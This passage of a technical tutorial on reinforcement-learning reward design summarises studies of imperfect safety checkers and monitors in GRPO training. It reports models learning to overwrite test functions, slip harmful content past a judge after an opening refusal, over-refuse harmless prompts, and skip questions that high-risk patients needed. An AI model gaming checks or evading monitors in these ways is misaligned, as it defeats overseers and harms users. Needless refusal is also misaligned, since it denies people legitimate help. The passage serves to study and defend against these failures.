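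With the binary reward, passed harm rose even though compliance on HarmBench fell, so a designer who looked only at the benchmark would have missed the rise. The evidence for it is limited. The rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, and a third judge, gpt-oss, found no significant change on those prompts. Two people also labeled responses from other Llama runs that Jev had passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. The final label was harmful for only 13.3% of these responses, and the two people often disagreed.

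Two judges tend to miss the same errors, so a designer can't multiply their miss rates to estimate their combined coverage. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses in a human-labeled set. Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, missed 15 of those 30, although independent errors would give an overlap of about 3. In the training runs, people confirmed that ten responses Jev had passed were harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one.

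Training can also teach a model to produce harmful responses that the judge misses. Lee and colleagues used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward. In both runs, WildGuard passed more responses that gpt-oss rated harmful, though the increase was significant in only one. Most of the responses behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied the harmful content.

False vetoes seem to have made some models refuse too much. When Jev's output fell in an uncertain range, one version of the reward used GPT-4o-mini's label instead. In a later check, GPT-4o-mini labeled 58.1% of the harmless responses in this range harmful. Llama models trained this way refused 49.7% and 39.3% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 25.6% and 15.7% using Jev alone. Jev alone wasn't always better. In the two Qwen runs, it raised refusals on the same prompts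 from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%.

The strongest argument for a judge is its low cost. Each run scored 76,800 responses for about $2 in calls to Jev. A person spending 30 seconds on each would need 640 hours.

### When checker errors weaken or reverse learning

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, analyze a checker whose verdict is the entire reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection, and whose mistakes are random. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. A correct answer earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho^+$, so the gap between them is

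$$1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

They prove that Dr. GRPO's average gradient is the gradient from a perfect checker multiplied by this factor. Standard GRPO has a further positive factor, because the checker's mistakes also change the spread of the rewards. Since $\rho^+$ is $1-c$ and $\rho^-$ is $f$, the factor is coverage minus the false veto rate, which is 0.65 for the checker from the earlier calculation and 0.10 for the list.

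To test this, the researchers flipped correct rewards at random while training Qwen3-0.6B with Dr. GRPO on grade-school mathematics. With no flipped rewards, the model reached 74.3% accuracy.

| Wrong answers passed | Correct answers rejected | Factor | Accuracy | Accuracy with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
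| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

Accuracy falls slowly until the checker is close to guessing. One correction estimates the checker's two error rates from labeled answers and divides the rewards by a factor calculated from them. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, this is equivalent to strengthening the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. The correction doesn't identify which of the checker's verdicts were wrong.

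When the factor is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness. When it is negative, meaning the checker vetoes correct answers more often than wrong ones, the formula implies that the gradient reverses and training makes correct answers less likely. El Mansouri and colleagues assume a positive factor, so the reversal is an inference from their formula. The factor for a real checker can be fairly close to zero. A reward model they measured on programming problems passed 53% of wrong answers and rejected 23% of correct ones, which gives a factor of 0.24.

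A separate correctness reward offers protection against false vetoes. If vetoed outputs score −1 and the tests are perfect, the gap is $1 + c - 2f$, where $c$ is the share of errors the checker catches and $f$ is the false veto rate. The gap turns negative only when $f$ exceeds $(1+c)/2$, which is 85% for a checker that catches 70% of errors. But this protection holds only on average. The rule that refused legitimate payments had a false veto rate of 100% on them, and a low rate on other actions doesn't make up for that.

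False vetoes also make up a growing share of all vetoes as the model improves. If a checker vetoes 70% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, about 4.5% of its vetoes are false when the model is right 40% of the time, and 39% are false when it is right 90% of the time. A checker that was useful early in training may later do more to discourage good answers than bad ones.

Training records alone can't reveal the errors that a checker accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Everything the trainer records, including the outputs, verdicts and gradients, has the same distribution whether or not all the accepted answers are correct. A monitor with access only to these records therefore can't detect whether the command that deletes three-day-old logs passed by mistake. The paper also shows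 that labels from audits can make such errors detectable, and uses these labels to correct training.

As with a list, measuring coverage takes labels from people, but an auditor can sample the vetoed and the passed outputs separately. If the checker vetoes a share $v$ of all outputs, and people find that a share $a$ of the vetoed outputs and a share $b$ of the passed outputs are wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{v\,a}{v\,a + (1-v)\,b}$$

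With $v = 44\%$, $a = 95.5\%$ and $b = 32.1\%$, this gives the same 70% as in the example. An auditor who labeled only the vetoed outputs could measure the false vetoes but not the coverage.

### Penalizing flagged outputs or discarding them

Instead of giving a vetoed output a negative reward, the trainer can drop it from the group, so that it contributes nothing to the update. In the log-file group, suppose the checker catches the wiped disk and three of the four unlisted errors. The advantages are:

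| Answer | Vetoed outputs earn −1 | Vetoed outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (3) | +1.21 | +0.58 |
| Missed error (1) | +0.13 | −1.73 |
| Caught error (4) | −0.94 | No update |

Discarding keeps strong pressure on the missed error but applies none to the four errors the checker caught. It also does less damage when a veto is false, because the correct answer only goes unreinforced.

The comparison changes for shortcuts that fool the tests. If the checker misses one, it earns 1 under either method. With discarding, nothing offsets that reward. With a penalty, a shortcut that the checker catches with probability $c$ earns $(1-c) - ck$ on average, which is less than an honest failure's 0 when

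$$k > \frac{1-c}{c}$$

This requires $k$ to be at least 0.11 at 90% coverage, 0.43 at 70% and 9 at 10%. A $k$ of 9 is far more than a group of eight can use without reinforcing ordinary errors, so low coverage makes such shortcuts very hard to suppress.

Researchers compared penalties with discarding by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems, in an environment where the submitted code could overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without a countermeasure, the trained model used this loophole in place of a working solution 79% of the time. With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced the rate to about 0% and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed better than one trained without the loophole.

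With imperfect monitors, discarding allowed more cheating and penalties led to fewer solved problems, as the arithmetic suggests. Use of the loophole rose above 20% in four discarding runs but only one penalty run. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). The weakest monitor, a Claude Haiku 4.5 judge, was right only about half the time during training, although it caught 85% to 95% of real uses of the loophole. With this judge, penalties still prevented the cheating, but discarding failed to prevent it in two of three runs. Under both methods, the model ended up worse at programming than it did with more accurate monitors. With three runs per setting and large differences between runs, these results are better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for its size.

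The one penalty run that failed used too small a penalty. A successful solution earned 3, correct formatting earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. The monitor was 90% accurate, so an attempt to cheat earned $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$ on average, more than the 0.5 for an honest failure. Any penalty above 3.33 would have made cheating earn less than an honest failure, but it would also have punished false positives more.

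Discarding flagged outputs failed when the monitor flagged too many. In one run, the monitor became less accurate as the model's responses grew longer, and it eventually flagged nearly all of them. The few outputs left in each batch were mostly cheats the monitor had missed, and within a few steps the model had learned to cheat. A designer who discards flagged outputs should therefore track the share that survives and stop training if it collapses.

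## Testing the trained model for both failures

After training with a safety term, a model may still do forbidden things, or it may have stopped getting the task right. Average reward can rise in both cases, so the designer has to test for each failure separately:

1. Sample outputs from the starting model and the trained model on the same held-out prompts. Count correct outputs, unlisted errors, listed unsafe outputs and fallbacks separately.
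2. Log every reward term during training as well as the total.
3. Retrain without the safety term, then with only the bonus removed, then with only the penalty removed.
4. Score all the models with a measure that the training reward didn't use.
5. Report rare high-risk cases apart from the average.

### Counting four kinds of output

The four shares sum to 100%, so if listed unsafe outputs fall from 6% to zero, the changes in the other three shares show what replaced them. Fallbacks need a further split by difficulty because a single fallback rate mixes losses with improvements. Handing a task over is a loss if the starting model usually solved it, but probably an improvement if the starting model never did.

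For a chat model, the equivalent is to report refusals of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones separately, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. When Beam's developers enlarged the teacher model used in safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, needless refusals fell by 48.7%, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell, by 3.1%. A single combined score could easily have hidden the drop in the pass rate.

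Testing for both failures requires outputs from the trained model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study penalties that target one fault in a reward, such as a preference for long answers. Such a penalty can remove the fault, shift the model toward a different one, or make its answers worse overall. They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish these outcomes, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response, because the set doesn't contain what the model writes after training. An auditor can distinguish them by sampling from the trained model and also measuring features that the penalty didn't target. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a fault rather than replaced it with another.

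A medical benchmark shows why both kinds of failure need their own number. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GPAgentBench-2K*, turned 2,428 records of real visits to general practitioners into test cases, with a language model playing the patient. The agent can ask questions, examine the patient and order tests. It ends the visit by either treating the patient or referring them to a specialist. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with plain GRPO, which combines everything into one reward, and with a constrained version that adjusts the weight on safety during training. The test set had 485 cases, of which 201 needed a referral:

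| Measure | Starting model | Plain GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Required referrals missed | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |

Constrained training did better than plain GRPO on all three measures, but it still missed 165 of the 201 required referrals, only three fewer than plain GRPO and well within chance. Unnecessary referrals, which are a kind of fallback, rose under both methods. An auditor who looked only at missed referrals would have concluded that training made the model somewhat safer, and would not have noticed the rise in unnecessary referrals.

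The safety penalty applied to every wrong choice between treating and referring, so poor coverage can't explain the missed referrals. They may have occurred because the penalty was the same for a missed referral as for an unnecessary one, or because the researchers capped its weight to keep training stable. Another possible reason is that a referral ends the visit before the agent gives a diagnosis, so the agent presumably can't earn the reward for a correct one. Chen and colleagues don't report runs that separate these explanations. The patients were simulated, and the referral labels reflect the norms of the institutions that supplied the records, so the rates may not carry over to real clinics.

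### Removing one term at a time

The average of each reward term shows where an increase in total reward came from. The designer should also log how much each term varies within a group, since only differences within the group affect training. The most direct check is to calculate the average advantage of each kind of output on a labeled sample. If the average is positive for unlisted errors, training is making them more likely.

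The following example is invented. Suppose the log-file reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for handing the task over and −1 for a listed unsafe output:

| Invented results | Correct | Unlisted errors | Listed unsafe outputs | Handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 54% | 6% | 0% |
| After, full reward | 42% | 28% | 0% | 30% |
| After, no bonus | 55% | 43% | 1% | 1% |
| After, no penalty | 43% | 24% | 4% | 29% |
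| After, neither | 56% | 39% | 5% | 0% |

With the full reward, the average rises from 0.34 to 0.57. The logs would show that handovers account for 0.15 of this increase, the drop in listed outputs for 0.06, and correct answers for only 0.02.

The safety term lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, since accuracy reaches 56% without it. The first two rows alone don't reveal this loss, because accuracy rises slightly between them. The bonus is responsible, since accuracy recovers when the designer removes the bonus and barely changes when they remove the penalty. The designer should keep the penalty, lower the bonus and train again, because the bonus of 0.5 was higher than the starting success rate of 40%.

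Lamparth and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO and subtracted reward for long answers, using three penalty weights, including zero, with four seeds each. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. With a weight of zero, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change at any weight, so a designer who tested only those questions would have missed the damage.

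Each version also needs several scores. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model, with the other training settings fixed. These are the scores for three of them on harmful prompts, in a test that tampers with the beginning of the model's response:

| Reward | Recognizes the danger while reasoning | Gives a safe final answer |
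|---|---|---|
| Safe reasoning only | 64.2 | 99.4 |
| Early recognition of harm only | 71.6 | 93.3 |
| Combined | 75.1 | 97.4 |

The model trained with the combined reward was best at recognition but not at giving safe answers. A designer who cares mostly about what the user sees might reasonably prefer the first version.

Removing a penalty can also reveal what it was preventing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that loses reward for unnecessary searches. Without that penalty, the agent tends to search more and more, because an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts. The designer should check the run without the penalty for new behavior as well as for a recovery in accuracy.

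The comparison is fair only if every run uses the same prompts, data mix and number of steps. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that leaving general reasoning problems out of the training data lowered the model's general ability and didn't improve its safety. A designer who changed the data along with the reward could easily have blamed the safety term for that drop. Each version should also be run with several seeds, since one run can fail by chance.

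If every unlisted output gets the bonus, removing the bonus or the penalty only lowers their combined weight $\beta + \lambda$, so the designer learns more by trying two or three values of that sum.

### Scores from outside the training reward

A score based on the training reward contains any error in that reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalized only the kind of cheating that their monitor could detect. That kind disappeared, so the monitor would have recorded no cheating, but another kind appeared in about 26% of outputs. The results were similar at every penalty size.

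A separate language model is a better source of labels than the training reward, but people should check a sample of its labels. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label 300 patient messages by urgency, and two researchers reviewed the labels and changed 114 of them.

The measure also has to be strict enough to count the errors that matter. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, tested three models on 200 synthetic patients with fever, based on statistics from 1,200 real visits to Nigerian primary health centers. The model had to choose between immediate referral, referral the same day and treatment at the health center. The benchmark's first version counted an emergency as safely handled if the model didn't send the patient home, meaning that it chose either kind of referral.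 The new version adds a strict criterion that accepts only immediate referral:

| Model | Emergencies not sent home | Emergencies referred immediately | Mild cases treated locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 23% | 95% |
| Rule that refers everyone immediately | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Llama 3.1 8B downgraded 77 of the 100 emergencies to a same-day referral, a delay that could kill a patient with meningitis or sepsis. It still got a perfect score under the lenient criterion, which counts only sending an emergency patient home as an error. A penalty based on that criterion would not apply to any of the 77 downgrades.

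The strict criterion isn't enough on its own either, since a rule that refers everyone immediately gets a perfect score on it. Gabriel and Olawuyi calculated each model's average weighted error under three sets of weights. With weights for a health system whose hospitals are nearly full, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest weighted error of the three models, even though it downgraded 77 emergencies. An auditor who reports a weighted score should therefore also report the raw counts.

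Gabriel and Olawuyi didn't train any of the models, so their results don't measure the effect of a safety penalty or its coverage. The results do show how much the choice of criterion can change how a model is judged. The patients were synthetic, and the cases covered only eight illnesses.

### Rare high-risk cases

A model can get worse on rare cases while its average performance improves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) reports this in simulated medical consultations. The agent, a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model, asks about one finding at a time and then chooses an action. Its reward is the value of that action for the patient's hidden condition, minus 0.03 for each question. Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they could calculate the best possible policy exactly.

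The table shows two of their tasks, diagnosing chest or abdominal pain and deciding on medication refills. In the refill task, the starting model had already learned from demonstrations.

| Task and model | Average value, all cases | Average value, high-risk cases | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, before GRPO | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, after GRPO | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
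| Refills, before GRPO | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Refills, after GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |

GRPO raised the average reward partly by training the agent to ask fewer questions. Asking fewer questions saves a little reward on every patient but does the most harm when the patient is seriously ill. In one high-risk case of abdominal pain, the best policy asked about four findings, chose emergency treatment and earned a reward of 0.83. The trained agent most often asked one question and admitted the patient to the hospital without emergency treatment, which earned 0.17.

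Only 2 of the 60 diagnosis test cases were high-risk, so their drop of 0.062 lowered the overall average by about 0.002. The drop itself is also uncertain. The GRPO figures for diagnosis are averages over three training seeds, but more seeds can't make up for having only two patients. Murphy and Saenz treat the result as an illustration. The refill task had 7 high-risk cases and a larger drop, but only one training run.

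The number of attempts per case also matters. After GRPO, the refill agent still produced at least one nearly optimal consultation in twelve attempts for every high-risk patient, but its average value on those patients had fallen by more than four fifths. The average is the relevant figure because each patient gets only one consultation.

Murphy and Saenz also tried rewarding questions that reduced uncertainty about the diagnosis. They left this reward out of the evaluation, so the agent couldn't score higher just by collecting it. The average rose to 0.313, and the value on high-risk cases was 0.157, almost the same as before training. This suggests that a different reward can avoid the loss, although the evidence again comes from two patients. The study didn't test a list of forbidden actions, so it can't show whether better coverage would have helped. Its simulated patients were also much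 simpler than real ones, with every finding either present or absent.

Getting enough high-risk cases takes deliberate effort. Zhou and Li oversampled messages that contained emergency keywords, but only 26 of their 300 test cases were emergencies. If a model missed half of 26 emergencies, the 95% interval for its miss rate would be roughly 31% to 69%. With 100 emergencies, it would be about 40% to 60%.

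### From symptoms to repairs

The table lists four common patterns, with a way to confirm the cause and the first repair to try:

| Pattern after training | Likely cause | How to confirm it | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed unsafe outputs fall while unlisted errors rise | Poor coverage | Unlisted errors rise less in the run without the penalty | Add the most harmful unlisted errors to the list, or check for their effects |
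| Reward rises while accuracy stalls | Diluted correctness | The logs show that most of the increase came from other terms | Pay the bonus only for correct outputs |
| Fallbacks rise on tasks the starting model could solve | Payment for caution too high | Fallbacks drop in the run without the bonus | Lower the fallback reward below the current success rate |
| The checker often vetoes correct outputs | Poor checker | People label a sample of the vetoed outputs | Correct the rules behind the false vetoes |

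A small rise in unlisted errors is normal, since they gain some of the probability that the listed outputs lose. If the average advantage of unlisted errors is positive, the penalty may be too large for the groups it appears in. The designer should then reduce the penalty before adding entries to the list, since a longer list triggers it more often.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an automated way to extend the list during training. The method checks the model's outputs for new faults, adds a penalty for each, and removes the penalty once the fault disappears. In a clinical counseling task, some rarer faults disappeared within a few training steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until training ended. One fault kept spreading, as it did in training without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered it.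 Removing a penalty carries some risk, because the Atari agents that had learned to avoid a catastrophe sometimes forgot, so the designer should keep testing for faults whose penalties have been removed.

Diluted correctness can slow learning even when the correct answer still earns the highest reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves this for a wrong output whose reward is above the model's average reward at the start of training but below the best output's. Training can then stall near the wrong output, because moving toward it also raises the average reward. A designer can check for this by listing the most common wrong outputs and comparing their rewards with the starting average.

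Fallbacks can rise even if the reward contains no bonus for them. Safety training often makes models less helpful on harmless prompts, according to *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). If fallbacks stay high in the run without the bonus, the penalty may be the cause. The designer can reduce the penalty or, as Li and Shi recommend, add credit for doing the task safely.

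The designer should calculate the checker's false-veto rate separately for each rule and each kind of task, since a low overall rate can hide one bad rule. Until the designer corrects that rule, the trainer can discard the outputs the rule vetoes instead of penalizing them.

Each repair needs a new test on prompts the designer didn't use to choose it. Murphy and Saenz trained one version of their diagnosis agent with separate updates for asking questions and for choosing an action. They used the same 60 cases to pick its best checkpoint, from step 40, and to report its results. That checkpoint's value on high-risk cases was 0.248, but the value had dropped to 0.158 by step 60, when training ended.
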